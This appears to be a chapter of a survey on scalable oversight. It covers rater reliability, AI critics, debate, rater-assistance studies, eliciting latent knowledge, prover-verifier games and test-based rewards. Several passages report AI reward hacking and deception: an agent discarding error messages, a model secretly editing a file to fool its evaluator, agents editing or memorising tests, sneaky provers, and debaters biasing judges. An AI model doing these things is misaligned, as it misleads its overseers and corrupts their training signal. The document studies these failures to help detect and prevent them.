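Raters can judge some qualities directly because there is no hidden outcome to verify. If a company wants its assistant to sound friendly and users find it cold, the company has failed, and an expert can't overrule the users. The same is largely true of whether a joke is funny or a text is pleasant to read. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations could have been wrong about the agents' methods, but their complaint that the papers were hard to follow was direct evidence of unclear writing.

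Ratings of this kind should come from the intended audience, because a text for patients may seem clear to a doctor but confuse the patients. Readers can also think they have understood a text when they haven't, so a developer who cares about comprehension should also ask them a few questions about the content.

Style control can remove part of what the developer wants to measure when the goal is readers' enjoyment. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. The clinicians on *MedArena* often gave depth and clarity as reasons for their votes, and these are real merits. But the platform's developers warn that voters could prefer persuasive but incorrect answers, so accuracy needs to be tested separately.

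Even on matters of taste, a rating is informative only if the rater has a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that people may have no preference about routine facts or standard greetings, and may give a score only because the form requires one. They recommend showing raters some items twice and varying the order. If a rater's scores for the same item differ widely, a small difference between two models' average scores probably means little.

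## Do critiques, debate and other AI assistance make raters more reliable?

A rater who would miss an error alone may recognise it once somebody points it out, so researchers have tried giving raters help from AI. This research is called scalable oversight because it aims to let people supervise systems whose work they could not judge unaided. Whether the help comes from a copy of the system that did the work or from another model, the rater has to judge the help too.

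### Why an objection can be easier to judge than an answer

A rater can show that a program is wrong with a single input it handles incorrectly, but to confirm that it is right they have to consider every input it might receive. Finding an input that fails may take an hour, but trying it takes seconds. In Kaufman and Murali's study, the programmers who approved a faulty assertion about two lists would probably have rejected it if a helper had suggested a first list that contains the number 1 twice.

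Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, say the key assumption is that judging an AI's help is easier than judging the original work. If so, people can first train a model on a task they can judge, such as pointing out flaws, and then use that model to help them judge harder work.

The advantage applies only to objections. A valid objection shows that an answer is wrong, but failing to find one doesn't show that the answer is right. Some objections are also as hard to check as the answer itself. If a helper writes that a drug is dangerous for people with a certain kidney condition, a rater without medical training is hardly better able to judge the answer than before.

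### Critiques of summaries and code

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained language models to write critiques of summaries. In one of their examples, a narrator describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and the text ends with "Minecraft Steve". The question is about the story's setting, and the answer describes a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. A rater who has skimmed the text can confirm this by checking its last line.

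Raters who saw critiques from a model found about 50% more flaws than raters who worked alone. Some of these flaws could have been trivial, so a more informative result comes from summaries that people had deliberately written to be misleading. The writers recorded the intended flaw in each summary, and raters who saw critiques found it 50% more often. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own answers were harder to criticise.

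McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to programs that ChatGPT had written. They trained their critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF, so they needed a way for raters to judge critiques of code even if they couldn't judge the code itself. They had contractors insert a subtle bug into a program, write down what it was, and then rank several critiques of that program. Because the contractors knew about the bug, they could see which critiques had found it.

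In an example from the paper, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". Its program checked whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT commented that a user could get around this by giving another folder a similar name. For example, a path that begins with "/safedir-private" would pass the check. A rater could easily miss this flaw, but can see it at once after reading the comment.

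CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who produced ChatGPT's training data, had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, could run the code, and took around 50 minutes per program. McAleese and colleagues think they did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and secondly because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. On errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. However, an earlier rater had noticed each of those errors, so the comparison leaves out the ones that people miss. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in training data that raters had called "flawless".

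The critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones and more nitpicks, and the researchers could adjust the software to catch more real bugs or invent fewer. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them, the edited critiques had fewer invented bugs than the model's own and about as many real ones. The contractors often deleted comments but seldom added any, so they contributed mostly by filtering out false objections, which people can do only if they can recognise them.

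### Debate over a passage the judge has not read

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method in 2018. They hoped that honest arguments would have the advantage, because an opponent can expose false claims.

Suppose a judge has to decide why a ship's captain turned back in a story the judge has not read. One debater says the ship was running out of fuel and quotes the captain announcing it. The other says the crew had threatened him and quotes a later scene in which he admits he made up the shortage. The judge can't search the story, but can compare the two quotations and ask why the first debater left out the admission. A judge who heard only the first debater would probably have believed that the ship was running out of fuel.

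*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears a single adviser who may be arguing for the wrong answer. The questions were about stories from QuALITY, the collection that Wen and colleagues also used. When people did the arguing, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one adviser. When AI models did the arguing, the figures were 78% and 80%, and the researchers detected no difference. The models of 2023 argued poorly for wrong answers, so judges could often tell that something was wrong without an opponent's help. Debate may therefore help more when the adviser is persuasive. Even after a debate between people, judges who were at least 95% confident were wrong 12% of the time.

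A later study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), tested judges on factual claims about COVID-19. After an AI debate, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. After advice from a single AI, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%, and the advice tended to make them more confident whether or not they were right.

Debate helps partly by giving judges evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that it helped judges answer questions about a passage they could not see. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that this advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage. Debate may therefore help less when a rater has all the evidence but lacks the skill to assess it.

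In many of these experiments, the baseline is a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees is right only 50% of the time. A real system is usually right more often than that, so this baseline does not show how people behave when they have good reason to trust the adviser.

### Debate as a source of reward

In a May 2026 paper, Elasky and colleagues asked whether debate could produce better labels for training, using AI models in every role, including as judges. One model, the proposer, proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for it. Another copy of the same model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. Unlike the judges who had not read the stories, these judges saw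 the whole task and the proposed solution.

The researchers tested five pairs of models and scored the judges on how well they recognised right and wrong solutions, weighting the two equally. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no detectable difference in the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while it rejected about as many right solutions as before. Reducing false positives is more useful for training than reducing false rejections, because a policy learns from the wrong answers that earn reward. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument hardly changed the verdicts.

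In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also worked differently when they had a critic. In one of these pairs, the share of sampled correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. With a critic, the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of testing them.

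Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also did not train any model on the resulting labels, and both kinds of task have answers that a computer can check. But the second failure, in which a judge stops checking because it has help, can happen to people too.

### 416 raters with and without help

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, looked for this effect by hiring 416 raters online and collecting 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Depending on the item, raters judged whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it, or which proposed answers to a question about a culture were true. Every item had a reference answer. Three people judged each item without help, three others with one kind of help, and three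 more with a second kind. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the committee's.

In the first kind of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence to discourage raters from simply following the AI. In the second, Gemini 3 Flash divided the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

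| | Help from Sonnet (three answers) | Help from Gemini (smaller questions) |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 65.3% | about 63% |
| Committee without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Committee with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items the AI got wrong, without and with help | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Items the AI got right, change with help | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Help hardly changed overall accuracy, but it changed which items people got right. Write $a$ for the share of items the AI gets right, and $q_1$ and $q_0$ for the committee's accuracy on items the AI gets right and wrong. The committee's overall accuracy is

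$$a\,q_1 + (1-a)\,q_0$$

For Sonnet, $a$ is 0.653. The committees' overall accuracy is therefore 0.653 × 0.763 + 0.347 × 0.367, or 62.5%, without help and 0.653 × 0.836 + 0.347 × 0.206, or 61.7%, with it. The gain on items that Sonnet got right almost cancels out the loss on the others. But committees can improve on Sonnet's answers only when they are right and Sonnet is wrong, which happened on 12.7% of all items without help and about 7% with it.

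The loss also affected judgements about safety. When a robot's task was unsafe and described in detail, unaided committees recognised this 89.7% of the time. The figure was 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's.

In one item, raters chose the better of two replies to a question about the harmful effects of music. Both replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking about a film the user had watched. All three unaided raters chose that reply, as had the person in the original conversation. Sonnet's explanation was that the film question seemed out of place, and Gemini's was that it was an invented or irrelevant reference. All six raters with AI help chose the other reply. The objection was plausible and specific, but nobody could check it, because the film may well have come up earlier in the conversation, which neither the raters nor the models could see.

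Offering alternatives did not solve the problem. Raters who picked from Sonnet's list of answers could not see how it had ranked them. Yet when its top-ranked answer was wrong and another on the list was right, they chose the right one only 11% of the time in the deception dataset and 16% in the dataset of paired replies. Gemini's method was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but in the culture dataset it answered 96% of the smaller questions itself, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

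Both kinds of help improved accuracy by more than 30 points on a small dataset, drawing on legal and medical sources, about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently. But Sonnet's help lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on questions that called for a web search. The helpers could not search the web, while the AI systems in the comparison could, so the raters received worse help on these questions than one would expect from the AI's own score.

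Shi and colleagues describe their comparison as observational because they collected the three conditions separately and have no record of assigning people to them at random. Group sizes were also uneven. On the robot tasks, 11 people worked without help and 43 with Gemini's. Each kind of help used a different AI, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. On the culture questions, the software at first discarded a quarter of the unaided answers because of how people had typed them. This error alone produced most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help until the researchers corrected it.

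The items were also unusually hard for AI. Shi and colleagues left out datasets on which a test model scored 70% or more, to leave room for people to improve on the AI. The similar scores of 62.5% and 65.3% therefore don't show that people and AI are about equally accurate in general. The drop on items the AI got wrong is harder to attribute to this selection, since each comparison covers the same items and the drop was large for both kinds of help.

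Even without help, the raters were right in some cases where Sonnet was wrong. Their mistakes overlapped less with either AI's mistakes than the two AIs' mistakes overlapped with each other. Choosing the right answer whenever either Sonnet or the unaided committee had it would have scored 78.0%. The researchers tried to choose between the raters' and the AI's answers using signals such as the AI's confidence and the raters' agreement. Across 260 combinations of dataset, signal and method, this was on average 0.3 points worse than using either the raters or the AI alone, whichever was better on that dataset.

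### Why a usually reliable adviser is hard to check

Bowman and colleagues reported a more promising result in 2022. People who chatted with an AI model answered difficult questions more accurately than either the people or the model alone, and the researchers suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reanalysed the conversations and found a simpler explanation for the result on one of the two sets of questions, which tested factual knowledge. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

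This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never checks the model's answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the others, which gives 55% overall. The model is right 60% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answer on the rest, together they score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 76%, but the person has caught no errors on the questions they couldn't answer. As the questions get harder, the person knows fewer of the answers, and the strategy becomes simply agreeing with the model.

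Recchia and colleagues base this on conversation length. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. This fits the simple strategy, but people may also ask more about harder questions, in which case the extra messages could still have helped. The other set, questions about long stories that people had no time to read, showed no such pattern. Nobody could have known those answers beforehand, so the strategy doesn't explain the benefit there.

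The researchers then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with the help of an early ChatGPT model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who chatted with it were right 69% of the time. People who also saw the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model alone.

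In the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation from Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4 and knew that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using a chatbot. Half also received a list of points to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

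The list did not help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so a participant who accepted all of them without any research would have done about as well.

Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. It raised their confidence in right answers by more, but the increase for wrong answers is still a sign that people misread what they found, because good use of evidence should lower confidence in wrong answers on average, even if most of the errors remain undiscovered. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research has a one-in-five chance of exposing it if it is wrong. A person who finds no problem should become slightly more confident, at about 79%. But in a fifth of the wrong cases the person will find the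 problem and their confidence will drop to zero, so average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall to about 63%.

Participants' notes suggest they went wrong because many took finding no contradiction as strong support for the answer, even when they had not understood the subject well enough to recognise one. A participant who had struggled with a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Experts later reviewed the lines of research GPT-4 had suggested for the 12 questions it got wrong, and judged that only 39% of these suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

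Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple methods they tested, with lay participants and two possible answers, and don't claim that longer debates would fail. They also say they know of no published test in which human judges did better with such a method than with a frontier model that simply argued for the answer it preferred.

### When can help work?

These results suggest that AI assistance makes raters more reliable only if the helper detects errors that the rater would otherwise accept and the rater can tell good objections from bad ones.

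A helper that makes the same mistakes as the system adds little. If a second AI watched the hovering robot hand through the same camera, it would probably report a grasp too, and the rater would become more confident in the wrong answer. A copy of the system may still help, because checking can be easier than solving. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, models that solved 60% to 74% of problems judged solutions correctly 76% to 91% of the time. But the two critic-judge pairs in which debate failed also showed this gap. In the successful pairs, unlike those two, the critic judged solutions better than the judge did alone.

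To see the rater's role, suppose 30 of 100 answers are wrong. A critic raises a valid objection to 18 of the wrong answers and an invalid one to 14 of the 70 right answers. The rater rejects an answer only when convinced by an objection.

| Rater | Wrong answers rejected (of 30) | Right answers rejected (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every objection | 18 | 14 |
| Accepts half of the objections at random | 9 | 7 |
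| Accepts 90% of valid and 10% of invalid objections | about 16 | about 1 |

A rater who can't tell the critic's valid objections from its invalid ones is only passing on some of the critic's opinions, and the developer could get the same labels by using the critic directly. A rater who can check specific claims adds something, even if they couldn't find the flaws themselves.

Before relying on such a method, a developer can measure both abilities with planted errors or withheld answers. The developer should look in particular at how often raters who have help still disagree with the AI when it is wrong.

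The form of the help also matters. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, in which raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. Shi and colleagues also suggest asking raters for their own judgement before showing them any advice. But the teaching experts in the study by Dong and colleagues had already scored every video themselves and still missed more than half of the AI's planted errors.

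Critics and debaters can't give raters information that they lack themselves. Debaters who have read a story can show the judge passages from it, and a critic can make up for a rater's lack of skill or time. But neither can tell the rater how a mortgage will turn out, though they may point out a risk the rater overlooked.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, write that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production. Companies may be using them without saying so, but then outsiders have no results to examine.

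### Steering a judge with true statements

A debater can influence what else a judge comes to believe even if the debaters make only true claims and the judge reaches the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), a theoretical paper, gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater who wants the judge to blame poor maintenance can prove that the bridge is unsafe by describing rusted bolts and overdue inspections, and leave out equally true evidence that lorries had been exceeding the weight limit. The judge correctly rules that the bridge is unsafe, but may form a one-sided idea of who is responsible.

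An opponent has little reason to object, since each statement is true and the verdict is right. Holland and colleagues analyse this in a formal version of debate, where one debater describes a long computation step by step by reporting the probability of each next result. The opponent can challenge a report that is clearly inaccurate. The debater also knows a fact that is not part of the question, and shifts every report slightly up or down depending on that fact. If the shift $\Delta$ is small enough, no single report is worth challenging, and the debater's chance of winning hardly changes. But over $T$ rounds, the amount the record reveals about the fact grows at least in proportion to

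$$\min(1,\; \Delta^2 T)$$

The shift always goes the same way, like a bias that raters share, so it adds up over many rounds. A shift half as large takes four times as many rounds to reveal as much, so a debater can be very subtle in a long debate.

The paper measures how much information the record contains. It involves no human judges, so it doesn't test whether a person would notice that information or be swayed by it. The risk is to later decisions, such as who should pay for the bridge. The paper doesn't show that a judge would reach a wrong verdict on the question under debate.

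Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge a pattern as well as a single report. The opponent averages the errors over the last $W$ rounds and objects if they are consistently biased in one direction. The smallest bias this can detect is proportional to $1/\sqrt{W}$, so checking four times as many rounds reveals a bias half as large but gives the judge more work. In the formal model, the judge can measure each error by repeating the step, but in the bridge example someone would have to decide what a balanced selection of the evidence looks like.

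## Can training rely less on what raters cannot check?

Critiques and debates are meant to improve the rater's judgement. A developer can also change what the rater sees, or reward the system for something other than the rater's approval.

### More views, logs and records

If raters can't see the result, the obvious remedy is to show it to them. OpenAI did this for the robot hand by adding white lines, though a second camera or a force sensor in the fingers might have worked better. For an AI agent that works on a computer, the equivalent is a record of the commands it ran, the errors it got and the pages it opened. People often rate such work without seeing this record. Lang and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT users, who could rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the web pages the model had read to write it.

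A record is useful only if the rater can read it. Logs can run to thousands of lines, and a rater with three minutes will miss most of them. A short list of failed commands would be more useful, as long as ordinary software compiles it. If the agent writes the list, the rater is again judging the agent's own account of its work.

The system must also be unable to control what goes into the record. The agent in the CUDA example improved its ratings by discarding error messages. Lang and Forré mention a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues in which a language model changed a file without its simulated evaluator's knowledge, so that the evaluator believed a checklist was complete.

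Extra records add little if one action can falsify them all. If three cameras each have a 10% chance of missing a fake grasp, and they miss independently, all three will miss only one fake in a thousand. But the robot may find a single position that looks like a grasp from every camera, and training favours such positions because they are rewarded every time. A force sensor is harder to fool by hovering, but the robot could learn to press its fingers against each other, so raters would need the sensor and the cameras together.

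### How many outcomes does a developer need to verify?

Verifying every outcome usually costs too much, but a developer may be able to verify some of them. In the earlier example of the robot hand, raters valued hovering at 0.8 and trying to grasp at 0.4 on average, while the true values were 0 and 0.5. Suppose the developer lifts the hand in a fraction $c$ of the episodes and records whether the ball comes with it, instead of asking a rater. If the reward model can tell the two behaviours apart and learns the average label for each, trying scores higher when

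$$0.4\,(1-c) + 0.5\,c > 0.8\,(1-c)$$

This requires $c$ to be above 44%, which is hardly a small sample. The developer can do better by giving each verified label more weight than a rating. With a weight of $w$, the condition becomes

$$\frac{w\,c}{1-c} > 0.8$$

Verifying 10% of the episodes is then enough if each verified label counts for slightly more than seven ratings. A few accurate labels can therefore correct many misleading ones, but only if the developer gives them more weight. The reward model must also receive some information that distinguishes a hover from a grasp, or it will average the labels for the two.

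Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested how best to divide a fixed budget between accurate and unreliable labels. They trained Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to answer questions with two possible answers, on subjects such as science, reading comprehension and everyday social situations. An accurate label cost one imaginary dollar and an unreliable one cost ten cents. A smaller model, with half a billion parameters, produced the unreliable labels. They trained Llama 3 on the unreliable labels first and then on the accurate ones.

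| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

With very little money, it was best to buy only cheap labels, because a handful of accurate ones barely improved the model. Buying only accurate labels was best with a lot of money, and a mixture was best in between. At $257, nine in ten labels should be cheap, which splits the money about evenly between the two kinds. Cheap labels move the model in the right direction, but each additional one improves it less, and at some point the next dollar is better spent on an accurate label.

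Mallen and Belrose also tried training on the cheap labels first, then buying accurate ones for the items on which the model was least certain. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% with a budget of $257, a difference within the margin of error, and made no difference at most other budgets. Putting two labelled examples in the prompt helped more, raising accuracy by up to 5 points, and it hardly mattered whether those examples had accurate labels.

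Larger models needed fewer accurate labels. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, 1,024 accurate labels did not reliably draw out the 8-billion-parameter model's knowledge, but they drew out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with as few as ten. This comparison is loose because OpenAI may have prepared its model for such tests in other ways, but it suggests that a capable model may already be able to answer the questions and that the labels mainly indicate which task to perform.

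This is encouraging for developers who can afford only a little verification, but the experiments leave out much of what makes RLHF difficult. The errors in the cheap labels were those of a small language model and may differ from people's. The models also classified a fixed set of items. In RLHF, the policy keeps producing new behaviour and training favours whatever raters wrongly accept, so the developer would have to keep verifying new outputs. For some outcomes, such as the mortgage, no accurate label is available on the day of the rating. Simulated outcomes may help, but they are also estimates.

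### Asking the system what it knows

Another approach is to verify the easy cases and hope the system generalises correctly to the hard ones. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines a version of this idea in which the system answers questions about what really happened.

Their example is a vault that guards a diamond. The vault has a camera and many locks, doors and other devices. An AI model predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the vault carries out the sequence whose predicted video people would rate most highly. Most of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look perfect.

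Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider installing more cameras, perhaps ones that watch each other. They think this is sensible, but that it may stop working once the system's plans become sophisticated enough. They also find it unstable, because the owner would be buying sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" favours asking the model itself. To predict correctly that a tampered camera will go on showing a diamond, the model must somehow take the tampering into account. A developer could therefore train a "reporter", a second output of the same network, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The training questions would come from simple situations, such as those in which a weak AI controls the vault and any tampering is obvious. The reporter would then have to answer the same questions in situations that people can't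 follow.

The difficulty is that two very different reporters would do equally well in training. The first, which the report calls the direct translator, puts the model's information about where the diamond is into human terms. For example, if the model represents what is at each point in space, the translator would look for the diamond among those points. The second, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

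In simple situations people are right, so both reporters give the same answers and the labels can't be used to tell them apart. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people. The translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe, since a person watching the video would think so. If the vault chooses its actions using the simulator's answers, it has the same incentive to tamper with the camera as before.

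Mistakes in the labels make this problem worse, because training then slightly favours the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose people answer 1,000 training questions and get five wrong. The simulator can match all 1,000 labels because it predicts the mistakes too, but the translator matches only 995. If the five mistakes were corrected, both could match every label and training would favour neither.

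How much this should worry us depends on which reporter training would actually find. Christiano, Cotra and Xu think training could plausibly find the translator, since the model already represents what is going on. But they wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so they imagined a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which it fails. One such situation is that training finds the human simulator instead. This possibility shows that training on easy questions does not guarantee honesty, but it does not show that such training would fail in practice.

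The Alignment Research Center's 2021 report expressed hope for significant progress within a year, but Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved in 2024. The center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, describes an approach that aims to distinguish cases in which the model predicts that the diamond will really stay in the vault from those in which it predicts that someone will tamper with the cameras. Instead of training the model to answer questions, this approach would look for something unusual in how the model reached its prediction.

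Other researchers look for the truth in a model's internal activations. Lang and Forré cite several studies from 2023 and 2024 in which a simple classifier, called a probe, could sometimes predict from the activations whether a statement was true, even when the model's output was false. They also cite work that interprets these findings differently. Wen and colleagues tried a probe on their misleading programs, and it did little better than guessing.

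A probe also has to pass a test against gold labels before anyone should rely on it. Researchers can measure how well it works on questions people can answer, but they again have to assume it works the same way on the rest. Sometimes there may be nothing for a probe to find. The hovering robot, for example, did not need to represent whether it was holding the ball.

### Correcting for what the rater believed

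A developer can also leave the ratings as they are but interpret them according to what the rater believed had happened. If a rater praised a hover because they thought it was a grasp, the praise should count as praise for grasping. This correction can fail even with an exact model of the rater's beliefs, because different goals may fit the same ratings. A more basic problem is that nobody has such a model, though Lang and Forré suggest building an approximate one from a large AI model.

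Such a model turns its input into a long list of numbers, and earlier research suggests that many human concepts correspond to simple weighted sums of those numbers. Lang and Forré would use two versions of the list. The first, $\hat\lambda(\xi)$, describes what happened according to the full record $\xi$ of an episode. The second, $\hat\epsilon(o)$, describes what the rater would have understood from their observation $o$. The developer first looks for weights $R$ that explain the ratings $G_{\mathcal O}$ in terms of what the rater understood:

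$$G_{\mathcal O}(o) = \langle \hat\epsilon(o), R\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean that we multiply each number in the list by its weight and add up the results. The developer then applies the same weights to what really happened:

$$G(\xi) = \langle \hat\lambda(\xi), R\rangle$$

The earlier robot example is this calculation with only one number in the list. In that example, holding the ball had to be worth 1 and hovering had to be worth 0.

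The second list is hard to obtain, and Lang and Forré suggest three ways to do it. If the rater only lacks information, the developer can give the AI model the same restricted view, such as the image from a single camera, while it learns the weights, and provide the full record only afterwards. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model may receive the full record from the start, in which case it learns to reward the behaviour that misleads raters.

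Showing the model only what the rater sees isn't enough if the rater lacks skill, because the model may notice things the rater misses. The developer could then instruct the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version in the hope that it has the same blind spots. Using a human simulator as a reporter hides the truth, but a simulator would be useful here because the developer wants to know what a person would believe.

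Both suggestions are speculative. The studies of false outputs and true activations suggest that a model can imitate a person in its answers without imitating them in its internal numbers. The proposal also assumes that the AI can recognise everything the rater cares about, including whether a difficult proof is correct. It also requires that raters can sometimes see every kind of problem. If they never recognise a hidden error, their ratings contain no information about how bad hidden errors are. Lang and Forré call these ideas preliminary and leave the experiments to others.

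They do work through a small example, inspired by the robot hand, that shows how extra knowledge about the rater can help. A hand moves around a grid of four squares, one of which contains a button it should press. The rater looks at the grid from one side, so they can see which column the hand is in but not which row. If the developer allows a press to have a different value in each of the 16 arrangements of hand and button, the ratings can't determine all the values.

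Now suppose the developer knows that the rater doesn't care how the grid is oriented. Only three arrangements then matter: the hand can be on the button, next to it or diagonally across from it. The rater's observations give enough equations to work out the value of each, so the ratings determine the goal. But the developer has to know already that orientation doesn't matter, because the ratings don't show it.

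### Answers trained to be checkable

A rater who lacks time or skill may judge an answer more accurately if it is easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained language models to write such answers. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. The researchers repeated the training in rounds, so each new verifier had to handle misleading solutions from earlier sneaky provers.

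Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. The researchers then asked people to check solutions under time pressure. As the provers' training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The improvement was the aim of the method, but it is still surprising because the provers had learned to write for a small language model, not for people.

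In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on apparent correctness made wrong answers more convincing, while training on actual correctness left the explanations unconvincing. The helpful prover, by contrast, gets a reward only for solutions that are both correct and acceptable to a checker, so a convincing wrong answer gets no reward.

That reward depends on knowing which solutions are correct, so the developer needs gold labels in training and must hope that the model will also write clearly on questions without them. The sneaky prover shows the risk if it doesn't. It learned from much the same verifier, but with the reward for correctness reversed, and people became worse at judging its work. A clear presentation is therefore not evidence of honesty unless we know how the developer trained the model.

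Two years later, leading systems still produce work that experts struggle to read. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports complaints at an October 2026 meeting of mathematicians that AI companies had flooded the field with papers "almost impenetrable to human minds".

### Program tests in place of ratings

When a computer can check the result, a developer may not need a rating. A program that fails a test earns no reward, however tidy the code looks. This removes the influence of length, confidence and style, but tests can pass incorrect programs and fail correct ones.

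They can accept faulty programs, because they try only some of the possible inputs. Suppose a program gives the wrong answer on 1% of inputs and the tests are a random sample. The chance that it passes 34 tests, the average number per problem in the collection used by Wen and colleagues, is

$$0.99^{34} \approx 0.71$$

A program that fails on 10% of inputs would pass only about 3% of the time, so the test suite usually catches frequent errors but often misses rare ones. If the developer trains on the test results, the reward favours programs whose remaining errors the tests miss. Wen and colleagues saw an extreme version of this when they based the reward on only the two simplest tests.

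Tests can also reject programs that work, as *SCCGBench* does when a program contacts a different service from the one the original programmer used. Rewarding a system on such a test teaches it to guess the test writer's choices, and comparing models by their scores underrates those that solved the problem another way.

Passing tests can become a goal in itself. An agent that can edit the test files can change them until its program passes, and one that can read them can write a program that stores and returns the expected answers. As with the vault's camera, the agent has access to the sensor used to judge it. A developer can keep the tests where the agent can't reach them and hold some back from training. A program that passes the tests used in training but fails many of the others was probably written to pass the first set rather than to do the task. But the held-back tests won't reveal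 a fault that neither set checks for, so people still need to look at what the tests cover.

### What does a machine-checked proof establish?

Mathematics allows a stricter check than program tests, which try only some inputs. A proof covers every case, and a computer can check that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, provided the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean.

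Without such a check, even specialists can be uncertain for some time. In February 2026, OpenAI published its model's attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. After hearing from experts, it thought at least five attempts were probably right. Experts had by then rejected another attempt that OpenAI had been confident was correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

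On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a far larger collection of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 families, each of which can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors.

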